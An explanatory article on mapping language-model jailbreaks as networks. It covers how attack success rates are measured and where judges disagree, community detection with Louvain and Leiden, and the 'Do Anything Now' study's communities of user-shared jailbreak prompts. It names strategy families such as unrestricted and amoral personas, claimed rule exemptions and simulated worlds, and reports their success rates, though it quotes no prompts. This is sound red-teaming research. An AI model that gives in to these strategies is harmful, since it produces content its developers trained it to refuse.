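# Graph and network maps of language model vulnerabilities

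## What is a model's vulnerability landscape, and how can it be represented?

A model's vulnerability landscape is the full pattern of which attacks work on it, for which requests, and how often. A network map of these vulnerabilities shows each way of attacking the model as a point and draws a line between two attacks that resemble each other or tend to succeed in the same cases. Public test sets hold thousands of inputs written to make chatbots produce text that their developers trained them to refuse, and the map is meant to help researchers see which of these inputs exploit the same weakness and which exploit separate ones.

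### Refusal training and jailbreaks

Language models first learn to continue text from a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining. They acquire most of their refusals later, when developers add safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) followed a published recipe for small open models. They trained the models further on sample conversations, some of them about harmful requests, and then on pairs of answers, one preferred over the other. This training produces a strong tendency to refuse, but it leaves gaps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls training against attacks effective, but notes that users can sometimes still obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request.

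A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel*, distinguish it from prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions that divert a model from its intended task. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the safeguards of leading AI models, reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. However, the expert time needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart in 2024–2025. A record of only whether a jailbreak exists would show no difference between those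 two models.

A request is what the attacker wants, such as help with a fraud. An attack strategy is the general idea for getting it, such as role play or disguised text. An attack template is a fixed text built on a strategy, with a slot for different requests, and a prompt is the input that the model receives. A dataset can contain very different numbers of each. The part of the HarmBench test set that Chang and colleagues used has 1,212 jailbreak prompts, made from 300 requests and 91 templates. Treating each prompt as a separate attack therefore counts each template about 13 times on average.

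Requests and strategies can vary independently, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses that separation in its test. Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), first plain and then reworked with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks, but three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the recognizable form of a jailbreak triggers refusals by itself and that the models failed to interpret the reworked text. Under either explanation, an attack's strength depends on the model it is used against.

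### When two attack success rates can be compared

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model complies. Researchers use it to rank both attacks and models, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings lack support. They treat a reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the kind of requests, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Two rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the estimates are accurate. In practice, this means using the same requests, the same number of tries and the same judge, which is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success.

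If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For *p* = 0.01, this is 1% with one try and 98% with 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study that compared two methods using these same numbers of tries. The study reported an 89% success rate for its own method, selecting the best of 392 responses per request, and 31% for a rival, generating one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the older model Llama 2 7B and collected 50 responses to each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Most jailbreaks in the study that supplied those requests had scored below 60% on the same model, though under a different judge.

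Changing the number of responses each method is allowed can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares a method that repeatedly rewrites the request with a template that wraps it in fiction. On the model Vicuna, rewriting led by 64% to 32% when it had up to 25 responses and the template had one. With at most five responses each, the template led by 66% to 16%. The change also gave the rewriting method fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

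The choice of judge causes even larger discrepancies. In the same study, translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Part of the gap comes from responses that only translated the request back into English, as 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses picked for final scoring did. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge gave Llama 2 a higher rate than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), while another gave Llama 3 the higher rate (7.7% against 3.5%). One human annotator's labels gave similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. Wan and colleagues also reviewed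 76 red-teaming papers, of which 66 report attack success rates and 23 don't define harm.

Using the same judge for every model does not remove the problem, because a judge can make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply on half of all attempts, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses of each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This gap arises if the judge labels 90% of the true successes and 30% of the failures as successes on one model (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60), but 76% and 16% on the other.

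The test requests can also distort the results. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" requests in one published set and found that fulfilling one would clearly violate the policy it was meant to test, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering the harmless ones raises a model's attack success rate even though the answers do no harm.

### The table behind every map

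All the representations discussed here start, at least in principle, from a table with a cell for each combination of attack, request and model. Each cell holds a compliance rate, the share of responses in which the model complies when the attack carries the request. The tables of Chang and colleagues are the best real example. They collected 20 responses from each of 150 models to every prompt and recorded the share that were not refusals. They call this share the model's vulnerability on that prompt, and the list of shares over all prompts its vulnerability profile. Because their judge checks for refusal, the cells measure willingness to answer, and a useless answer counts the same as a dangerous one.

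Real tables are mostly empty. The 91 templates and 300 requests from HarmBench allow 27,300 pairings, of which the 1,212 prompts cover about 4%. An empty cell means nobody tried the pairing, not that the rate is zero. A filled cell summarizes the range of continuations a model might have produced after a single prompt. Zhou and Wang (2026) call this range a "landscape" in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, and they found risky continuations close to replies that looked safe.

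The following table is invented. It has five attacks, two requests and two models.

| Attack | Model 1, fraud | Model 1, hacking | Model 2, fraud | Model 2, hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional scene | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Assumed persona | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rare language | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Letter cipher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

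Four of the five attacks have the same average success rate, 0.45, so they would tie in a ranking by that measure. But their rows are quite different, and a map is meant to keep some of that difference while remaining readable.

A taxonomy sorts the attacks into named categories, usually arranged as a tree. The sorting is based on the idea behind each attack, not the numbers in the table, and experts can disagree about it. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) has seven families, one of which covers both impersonation and fictional scenarios, so the fictional scene and the assumed persona would go together. Lin and colleagues would separate them, with fictional scenes under attacks that exploit instruction following and personas under attacks that exploit a model's ability to generalise. Broad families are also less informative. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, 51.0%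 of the dialogues used impersonation or fiction, so a tester would learn little about those dialogues from that single label.

An embedding map gives each attack a position in space. The position comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. If the embeddings are based on the wording of the five attacks, the three in ordinary English will probably lie near one another, far from the rare language and the cipher. Unlike a taxonomy, such a map shows degrees of similarity, but someone still has to define and name any groups on it. Embeddings can also be based on behaviour. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) embeds the responses of 82 models to the same prompts, so that models that answer alike lie close together. Embedding the rows of the invented table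 in the same way would place the fictional scene beside the rare language.

A network keeps only the relations between pairs of attacks. The attacks are its nodes, and the links between them are its edges. An edge may carry a weight, a number for the strength of the link. Suppose an analyst draws co-success edges, which link attacks whose rows rise and fall together. The fictional scene is then strongly linked to the rare language, and the assumed persona to the emotional appeal, each with a weight of about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The cipher has no strong link to any other attack. The analyst could also add similarity edges between attacks with similar wording, which would probably join the scene, the persona and the appeal. Each kind of edge forms a layer over the same five nodes, and only the link between the persona and the appeal would appear in both layers. A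 community is a group of nodes with more links among themselves than chance would produce. Five nodes are too few to identify a community with any confidence, and in larger networks the communities found depend on how the analyst builds the edges and models chance.

The invented numbers deliberately favour the network by having attacks from different families succeed together. If the two role-play attacks had matching rows, the taxonomy would have captured the pattern with less work.

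The word "graph" has two other uses in this literature. Some automated attacks, part of the family of search methods that Lin and colleagues survey, arrange candidate prompts in a tree or graph and search through it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) draws graphs of the computation inside a model, where the nodes are internal features and the edges show how strongly one feature influences another.

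### Three tests for a map

Each of these maps discards information, so it has to offer something that the plain table does not. One test is to hide some cells, or a whole model, predict the missing rates from the map, and compare the errors with those of a simple guess. Helm and colleagues did this with 79 of their models, using 50 to build the predictor and 29 to check it, over 200 random splits. They used responses to 50 of 2,622 prompts to identify the most susceptible quarter of models. Their map combined with the success rate on those prompts scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.25. The map alone scored 0.87. The map helped most with five prompts or fewer, and as the number grew, the success rate alone did as well, so a map can pass this test and still add little when more measurements are possible.

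It is harder to show that attacks grouped on a map share a cause. If they do, a repair that stops one should weaken the others. Joint success is only a hint of a shared cause, because two powerful templates will both succeed wherever almost every attack does. Chang and colleagues correct for this by estimating, for each model, how strong each template is and how hard each request is to refuse, and subtracting both. What remains is specific to the pairing of template and request. This correction does not help when a judge misreads two attacks in the same way. For example, a judge that only searches for refusal phrases might count any attack that produces nonsense as a success.

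The remaining test is whether a map shows what is untested. The benchmark of Maple and colleagues covers single text prompts and leaves out longer conversations, images and systems that use tools. A network drawn from its results would have no nodes for attacks of those kinds and no sign that they were missing. An embedding map has empty regions, but these may hold undiscovered attacks or no workable text at all. The table lists pairings nobody has tried, but only for attacks and requests already in it. To pass the test, a map would have to help testers find new failures more often than choosing at random would.

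## How is a collection of attacks turned into a network?

To draw a network from a set of attacks, an analyst has to decide what each node stands for, what an edge means, how strong a relation must be to count as an edge, and how to divide the network into communities. Different choices can produce quite different maps from the same test results.

### Choosing the nodes

Prompts are the easiest nodes to collect because each is a text that already exists. *Do Anything Now* (2023), for instance, grouped jailbreak prompts that internet users had shared. However, prompts made from one template are almost identical, so they will form a tight community regardless of the other data. Using templates as nodes avoids this, but two templates that express the same idea in different words remain separate. To join them, the analyst has to use strategies as nodes, which requires judging which strategy each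 text uses. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), the language model GPT-4 extracted tactics from jailbreak prompts, and the study sorted the tactics into clusters. Errors in these judgments carry over into the network, because a node that mixes two strategies has the edges of both.

Models can also be nodes. Chang and colleagues correlated the vulnerability profiles of every pair of their 150 models, which gives 11,175 possible edges. This kind of network groups models that fail in similar ways, rather than grouping attacks. Some networks contain more than one kind of node. *STAR-Teaming* (Jung, Lim and colleagues, 2026), for example, combines attack strategies with model responses.

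### What an edge can mean

An analyst can draw similarity edges from the attack texts alone, by counting the words that two attacks share or measuring how close their embeddings are. Embeddings can link paraphrases that have few words in common. Neither measure depends on whether the attacks work.

A third way to measure similarity uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared activations for the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, and found that the differences clustered by type of jailbreak. In the Vicuna models, fictional attacks also lay near one another, as did attacks that dictate the style of the answer, but this pattern was weaker in two other models. The paper notes that the clusters resemble those a person would make by meaning, and that attacks that lie close together do not necessarily share the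 same underlying process.

Co-use edges join strategies that attackers put into the same prompt or conversation. In the red-teaming challenge behind *Guarding the Guardrails*, annotators assigned 2,296 labels from the seven attack families to 1,364 dialogues, and most dialogues had several technique labels. One pair of techniques appeared together in 20 conversations, 6 of which succeeded. Those 6 successes don't show whether either technique would have worked alone, so they can't be used to draw a co-success edge.

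Links based on co-use can also have a direction. *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) mapped conventional hacking techniques from a public catalogue, drawing an arrow from one technique to another if at least 51% of the adversaries who use the first also use the second. The arrow may run only one way, since most users of a rare technique may also use a common one that has many other users.

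To build co-success edges, testers must try each attack separately on the same requests or the same models. An edge's weight can be the correlation between the two attacks' rows in the results table, or the number of cases in which both attacks work. These edges take the most work to obtain, but they are the only ones discussed so far that give direct evidence of whether two attacks exploit the same weakness.

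Transfer edges are arrows between models. The weight of the arrow from model 1 to model 2 is the percentage of successful attacks on model 1 that also work on model 2. Suppose 10 attacks work on model 1, 90 work on model 2, and 9 work on both. The arrow from model 1 to model 2 has a weight of 90%, and the arrow back has a weight of 10%. The weights differ because model 2 is much more vulnerable, which an undirected edge would not show.

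### From attacks and models to attacks alone

Co-success data form a bipartite network, with attacks on one side and models on the other. Each edge joins an attack to a model on which it works. To get a network of attacks only, the analyst projects this one, linking any two attacks that work on the same model. The weight of the edge between two attacks is the number of models on which both work. If B_ik is 1 when attack i works on model k and 0 otherwise, the weight for attacks i and j is the sum of B_ik × B_jk over all models k.

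The projection does not record which models two attacks share. *Bi-clique Communities* (Lehmann, Schwartz and Hansen, 2007) shows the consequence with an example about actors and films that carries over to attacks. Suppose four attacks all work on one model and no others. Then suppose four other attacks work across six models, with each of the six possible pairs of attacks sharing a different model. Both cases give the same projection, in which an edge of weight 1 joins every pair of attacks, but the first points to one badly protected model and the second to weaknesses spread over six. The number of models each attack works on (one in the first case, three in the second) would distinguish them, but analysts usually drop it when they project. Lehmann and colleagues propose searching the two-sided network directly for sets of attacks and models in which every attack works on every model, so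 that each group of attacks comes with the list of models that explains it.

Projection also creates many edges from a single model. If 40 attacks work on one model, the projection links every pair of them, which produces 780 edges. This is why even a random two-sided network has a highly clustered projection, as *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs* points out. If a test set includes one very weak model, the attacks that work on it will form a dense cluster in the network, even if they have nothing else in common.

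### Deciding which links to keep

Most weighted networks of attacks link nearly everything to everything, so the analyst must remove weak edges to see any structure. The simplest way is to apply one cut-off to the whole network. The hacking study had 376 possible arrows and set its cut-off at their median, 51%, which left half of them, or 188 arrows among 33 techniques. The density of that network therefore depends on the cut-off rule as much as on the hackers.

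The structure of a network can depend heavily on the correlation cut-off for linking two models, as the 150 models in Chang and colleagues' study show. Profiles from two copies of the same pretraining run, given the same safety training with different random seeds, correlate at 0.984 on average. The average is 0.779 for runs on different data. Judging by these averages, a cut-off of 0.9 would leave mostly isolated pairs, while a cut-off of 0.7 would join most of the models into one connected group.

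A single cut-off also favours nodes whose edges are all strong. The disparity filter instead compares each edge with the other edges of the same node. It keeps an edge if its weight is significantly larger than expected if the node's total weight were spread at random across its edges. In *backbone*, Neal (2022) applies both methods to air traffic between 382 US airports. A cut-off at the average weight left a dense network dominated by busy East Coast routes, while the disparity filter removed 91.4% of the edges and made the hubs visible. In a network of attacks, the filter could keep a rarely successful attack's strongest link, which a single cut-off would remove.

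Edges that count shared cases need a further correction, because common attacks overlap by chance. In the *Guarding the Guardrails* data, the two most frequent families appear in 696 and 624 of the 1,364 dialogues. If attackers chose them independently, the two would appear together in about 318 dialogues (696 × 624 / 1,364). Two less frequent families, with 100 and 139 dialogues, would appear together in about 10. An overlap of 50 dialogues would be far below chance for the first pair but about five times chance for the second.

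Neal recommends building this correction into the choice of edges. The method generates random two-sided networks that match the real one, on average, in how many links each node has. It keeps an edge only if the real overlap exceeds what these random networks produce. For attacks and models, this accounts for some attacks being generally strong and some models being generally weak. Neal tested the method on 30 invented people and 75 invented events, divided into three groups. People had an 80% chance of attending each of their own group's events and a 20% chance of attending any other. Every pair of people shared at least three events, so the plain projection joined everyone. The disparity filter kept no edges because it worked from the projection. The method that used the original attendance table recovered the groups.

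With many attacks, some pairs will pass even a good test by chance. A hundred attacks form 4,950 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% significance level would produce about 250 false edges if none of the attacks were related. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which links online forums that share users, uses a stricter level to account for the number of pairs.

A network's structure depends a good deal on the method used to build it. *The Impact of Projection and Backboning on Network Topologies* (Coscia and Rossi, 2019) applied 12 combinations of projection and edge removal to two-sided data. The results fell into two groups with very different structures.

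The surviving edges can keep their weights or all count as 1, and the evidence on which is better is mixed. In a network of countries and their products, *Two-mode geometry controls multiscale organization in bipartite systems* (2026) found that a weighted projection roughly preserved the original structure and an unweighted one did not. However, *Detectability threshold in weighted modular networks* (Radicchi, Silva and colleagues, 2025) shows that weights carrying no information about communities make those communities harder to detect. Compliance rates based on one or two tries per attack might well be such weights.

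### Scoring a division into communities

Once the edges are in place, the analyst looks for communities, and the usual score for a proposed division is modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it as

Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over all communities c. L_c is the number of edges with both ends inside community c, and m is the number of edges in the whole network. A node's degree is the number of edges attached to it, and d_c is the total degree of the nodes in c. In a weighted network, these counts become sums of edge weights.

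The first term, L_c/m, is the share of all edges that lie inside community c. The second, (d_c/2m)², is approximately the share expected by chance. The m edges have 2m ends, of which d_c belong to nodes in c. If someone cut every edge in half and rejoined the ends at random, this is roughly the probability that an edge would have both ends in c. This null model keeps the degree of every node, so it accounts for some attacks having many links.

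In an invented example, six strategies, A to F, have seven similarity edges: AB, BC, AC, DE, EF, DF and CD. They form two triangles joined by the edge CD. If the communities are ABC and DEF, each has three internal edges and a total degree of 7 (2 + 2 + 3). Each therefore contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, giving a modularity Q of 0.357. Moving C into the second community lowers Q to 0.122. Putting all strategies in one community always gives 0, because the actual and expected fractions of edges inside it are both 1. A division that separates linked strategies can score below 0.

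Modularity (Q) is always less than 1. Fortunato and Barthélemy report that values above 0.3 to 0.4 usually indicate real communities, but random networks can also have high values, and small communities can be merged into larger ones.

### The Louvain and Leiden algorithms

Six strategies can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and the number grows so fast that no program can check every division of a large network. Analysts instead use methods that find a good division, but not necessarily the best one. The two best known are Louvain and Leiden, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018) compare in *From Louvain to Leiden*.

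Louvain starts with every node in its own community. It goes through the nodes one at a time and moves each to the neighbouring community that raises Q the most, or leaves it in place if no move would raise Q. It repeats these passes until no node moves. Then it collapses each community into a single node, adds up the edges between them, and starts again on the smaller network. It stops when neither step raises Q.

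Louvain takes the six strategies in alphabetical order. It first joins A to B, which raises Q by 0.102. Joining A to C would raise Q by only 0.082, because C has more edges and a link to it is therefore more likely under the null model. C then joins A and B. D joins E, but E then moves to F because D has more edges than F. On the second pass, D joins E and F. The collapsed network has two nodes, and merging them would bring Q back to 0, so Louvain stops with the groups ABC and DEF.

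This procedure can produce disconnected communities because it moves nodes one at a time and never splits a community. Suppose a role-play strategy is the only link between two sets of strategies in the same community. If Louvain later moves the role-play strategy elsewhere, the two sets have no path between them inside the community. They still stay together under one label if moving any single remaining strategy would not raise Q. Once Louvain has collapsed them into a single node, it cannot separate them. On six large networks, including ones of scientific papers and web pages, Traag and colleagues found that up to 16% of Louvain's communities were disconnected. Up to 25% were badly connected, meaning that splitting them would have raised Q. A tester could therefore mistake such a community of attacks for a single weakness, even if every edge were correct.

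Leiden adds a step between moving the nodes and collapsing the communities. After the moves, it splits each community into single nodes and rebuilds it. Nodes can merge only with others from the same community, and only if both sides have strong enough links to the rest of it. Leiden chooses at random among the mergers that raise the score, favouring those that raise it more. A community that does not hold together comes out in several pieces. Leiden then collapses each piece, rather than each original community, into a single node. Pieces from the same community start the next round together, but they can now move to different communities. Leiden also saves time by revisiting only nodes whose neighbours have moved.

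Traag and colleagues prove that every community is connected after each round of Leiden. If the rounds continue until the result stops changing, moving any group of nodes out of its community can't raise the score. The first round alone can leave more badly connected communities than Louvain does, so fixing this takes several rounds. On the six networks, Leiden's highest Q exceeded Louvain's by at most about 0.013. For a map of a few hundred attacks, where speed hardly matters, the guarantee of connected communities is the main reason to prefer Leiden.

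### Several kinds of edge at once

An analyst who keeps similarity and co-success edges in separate layers has a multiplex network. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (Battiston, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a network in which every layer contains a copy of every node. Links can also join copies of the same node across layers.

A second layer connects the same six strategies with three co-success edges: AD, BE and CF. If the strategies are split into ABC and DEF, neither community contains an edge from this layer, and each has a total degree of 3 out of 6, so the score is 2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.5. If they are split into AD, BE and CF, each community contains one of the three edges and has a total degree of 2, so the score is 3 × (1/3 − 1/9) = 0.667. No pair of strategies is connected in both layers, so strategies with similar wording never succeed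 together. A developer who trained a model against A and then checked only B and C, which are worded like A, would miss D, which succeeds together with A.

*Explicit Objective Functions in Modularity-Based Community Detection on Multiplex Networks* (Evmenova and Chunaev, 2026) distinguishes three ways to combine layers. The analyst can merge them into one network, look for one division that scores well across all layers, or divide each layer separately and reconcile the results. Merging is the simplest, but the outcome depends on how the layers are weighted. In the example, the similarity layer has seven edges and the co-success layer has three. The last two columns of the table give scores for the merged network, first with all ten edges weighted equally and then with each layer given the same total weight.

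| Division | Similarity layer | Co-success layer | Merged, equal edges | Merged, equal layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC / DEF | 0.357 | −0.500 | 0.100 | −0.071 |
| AD / BE / CF | −0.337 | 0.667 | −0.035 | 0.166 |

Weighting every edge equally favours dividing the attacks by wording, while weighting the two layers equally favours dividing them by success. Similarity edges take less work to produce than co-success edges, so a real collection will probably contain many more of them. Merging the layers without adjustment would then produce a map that mostly reflects wording, with the few co-success edges having little effect.

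Letting the software choose the weights does not solve the problem. Evmenova and Chunaev show that software looking for one division with the highest average score over the layers can always score at least as well by giving a single layer all the weight. In their test on Cora, a network of scientific papers, all three ways of combining layers put all the weight on citations, but fixed equal weights produced divisions that better matched the papers' subject categories.

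Mucha, Richardson and colleagues (2009), in *Community Structure in Time-Dependent, Multiscale, and Multiplex Networks*, instead let a node belong to different communities in different layers. Their version of modularity is

Q = (1/2μ) Σ [(A_ijs − γ_s k_is k_js / 2m_s) δ_sr + δ_ij C_jsr] δ(g_is, g_jr)

The sum runs over all pairs of nodes i and j and all pairs of layers s and r. A_ijs is the weight of the edge between i and j in layer s, k_is is the total weight of i's edges in that layer, and m_s is the layer's total edge weight. The resolution parameter γ_s is normally 1, and higher values give more and smaller communities. δ_sr equals 1 when s and r are the same layer and 0 otherwise, and δ_ij does the same for nodes. The first part of the bracket is ordinary modularity, calculated layer by layer. C_jsr is the coupling, or link strength, between the copies of node j in layers s and r,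 and it is either 0 or a value ω that the analyst chooses. The last factor equals 1 when the copy of i in layer s and the copy of j in layer r are in the same community. 2μ is twice the total weight of all edges and couplings.

Coupling raises the score whenever two copies of the same node share a community. With ω = 0, the layers do not affect each other, and the best division of the six strategies is ABC / DEF in the first layer and AD / BE / CF in the second. This scores 0.45, against 0.10 for ABC / DEF in both layers. With ω = 2, ABC / DEF in both layers scores 0.59, because all six strategies keep their copies together. The separate divisions score 0.39, because they can keep at most two strategies' copies together. The map would therefore place A, B and C in one community in the co-success layer, although no two of them succeed together.

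The effect is just as strong in real data. Mucha and colleagues applied the method to 1,640 university students with four kinds of tie, such as Facebook friendships and shared rooms. They found 1,036 communities with ω = 0, 122 with ω = 0.1, 31 with ω = 0.5 and 16 with ω = 1. At ω = 1, every student belonged to the same community in all four layers.

*Evolution of network architecture in a granular material under compression* (2016) reports that there is no agreed way to choose the coupling strength ω. *Unspoken Assumptions in Multi-layer Modularity maximization* (Hanteer and Magnani, 2020) adds that it is not always clear what kind of communities the coupled score favours. For attacks, it seems sensible to divide each layer separately first and then raise ω gradually. If a community spans the wording and success layers only when ω is high, the agreement between them comes from the setting,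 not the test results.

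## What did community detection on real jailbreak prompts find?

*Do Anything Now* collected jailbreak prompts that internet users shared in the year after ChatGPT's release and made the first large network map of them. The map is now a historical record, since newer models have long replaced the six that the researchers tested, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) still uses its communities to list common jailbreak strategies.

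### From 1,405 prompts to 131 communities

The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts that users had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them in a place meant for jailbreaks. Three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts as a check and agreed almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show how often the tags were right. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, called the collection's labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand before reusing them.

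To build the network, the researchers compared every pair of jailbreaks by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Analysts usually divide this number by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, so that identical texts score 1. The researchers linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. Of the 986,310 pairs among the 1,405 prompts, 0.457% met this threshold, giving about 4,500 links. On average, each prompt was linked to about six others.

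The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into 131 communities, with a modularity of 0.851. Three other algorithms, run at the same cut-off of 0.5, found between 127 and 140 communities, with slightly lower modularity.

According to the study, 119 of the communities (90.84%) had fewer than nine prompts. The researchers closely examined 11 larger ones, although the percentage implies that there were 12. These large communities probably hold a minority of the prompts. The first version of *Do Anything Now*, from August 2023, used the same method on 666 prompts and found 74 communities, the largest eight of which held about 30% of the prompts.

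### Choosing a prompt to represent each community

Jailbreaks in this collection average 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), so reading a whole community takes time. The researchers used closeness centrality to pick one prompt to represent each of the 11 communities. A node's closeness is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of its shortest distances to them, counted in links. In a community of five, a prompt that links directly to three others and is two steps from the fourth scores 4 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, compared with 1 for a prompt that links directly to all four. The prompt with the highest closeness is therefore the one most similar to the rest, either directly or through few intermediate versions. The researchers marked the phrases in each representative prompt that recurred elsewhere in its community, and they chose a name for each community after reading its prompts.

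The table below describes the 11 communities by kind. The success rates come from the first version of the study, which tested only eight of the communities.

| Kind of prompt | Accounts that shared it | Average closeness | Days from first to last prompt | Success rate on GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several tactics combined | 40 | 0.878 | 280 | 87.6% |
| Profane persona | 39 | 0.703 | 271 | 80.9% |
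| Unrestricted persona | 39 | 0.686 | 276 | 50.8% |
| Fixed opening text | 35 | 0.846 | 252 | 76.6% |
| Claimed exemption from the rules | 32 | 0.463 | 123 | not tested |
| Storytelling | 24 | 0.756 | 204 | not tested |
| Amoral persona | 22 | 0.561 | 159 | 51.5% |
| Replacement guidelines | 16 | 0.577 | 202 | 66.2% |
| Fictional setting | 16 | 0.742 | 265 | not tested |
| Two opposed roles | 14 | 0.665 | 224 | 68.6% |
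| Simulated world | 7 | 0.975 | 68 | 84.6% |

Average closeness measures how tightly connected a community is. The simulated-world community had nine prompts in the first version, and an average of 0.975 results if 35 of their 36 possible pairs are linked. The prompts are nearly all close copies of one another. In the claimed-exemption community, the average of 0.463 means two prompts are typically more than two steps apart. Many pairs there fall below the similarity cut-off and share a community only because a chain of intermediate versions connects them.

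### Spread and lifetime

The links in this network have no direction or date, so the researchers tracked a community's spread by looking up when and where users had posted its prompts. Communities generally started on Reddit or Discord and usually reached websites last, with an average lag of 23 days. The unrestricted persona, for example, appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. The amoral persona took 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Some people who posted it had asked others to keep it off public platforms.

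These patterns changed within a year. When the first version's data ended in May 2023, the amoral persona was still only on Discord, and the researchers concluded that jailbreaks were becoming shorter and moving to private platforms. The full year of data reversed both conclusions, as jailbreaks grew longer and more than 75% of them came from websites from September 2023 onward. Two of the 11 large communities, claimed exemption and storytelling, appeared on only one website.

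The larger communities lasted 208 days on average and involved seven sources and 24 accounts, while the small ones lasted 42 days and involved two sources and two accounts. Part of the difference in lifetime arises because it is measured from the first prompt to the last, and a group with more prompts has more chances to include an early or late one. Another reason, the researchers suggest, is that users copy and adapt the prompts that work and abandon the rest.

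The table gives this explanation only mixed support. The unrestricted persona was one of the most widely shared kinds, but it had the lowest success rate of the eight tested. The simulated world had the second-highest rate, but only seven accounts shared it. However, the test used a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and the unrestricted persona may have worked better when it first appeared in January.

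*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that people copy what works. It studied prompt injections in an online game from 2023–24. Players attacked one another's accounts, each guarded by a language model, and could read every attack made against them. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had broken their own defence and 0.72% of those that had failed. They used 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the time but had never reached them. However, the game told players whether each attack had worked, whereas forum users have to test a prompt themselves or rely on the comments.

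### Did success depend on the community?

The researchers also used the communities to choose prompts for a large test. From each of the 11 communities, they took the earliest prompt, the latest, the one with the highest closeness and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked each question five times with each prompt. This produced 107,250 samples for each of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna. ChatGLM also judged whether each response answered the question, with 89.8% accuracy on 400 samples that the researchers had labelled by hand.

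On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks raised the average success rate from 41.0% to 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. On PaLM 2, the average rose only from 52.8% to 55.5%. The rates without a jailbreak are high partly because the prohibited scenarios include legal and financial advice, which most of the models gave readily.

Success rates differed between communities, from 50.8% to 87.6% in the first version, but each figure comes from only three prompts. Prompts in the same community could also differ a lot. The best of the three prompts with a profane persona succeeded 99.2% of the time, so the other two must have averaged about 72%. Neither version compares the variation within communities with the variation between them, which would be necessary to show that membership predicts success.

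Prompts from large communities were slightly more successful on GPT-3.5, averaging 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for a random sample of 129 prompts from the remaining communities. The gap was wider for very effective prompts, with 67.3% of the prompts from large communities having success rates above 80%, compared with 38.8% of the others. But 16 of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and a tester who tried only the large communities would have missed them.

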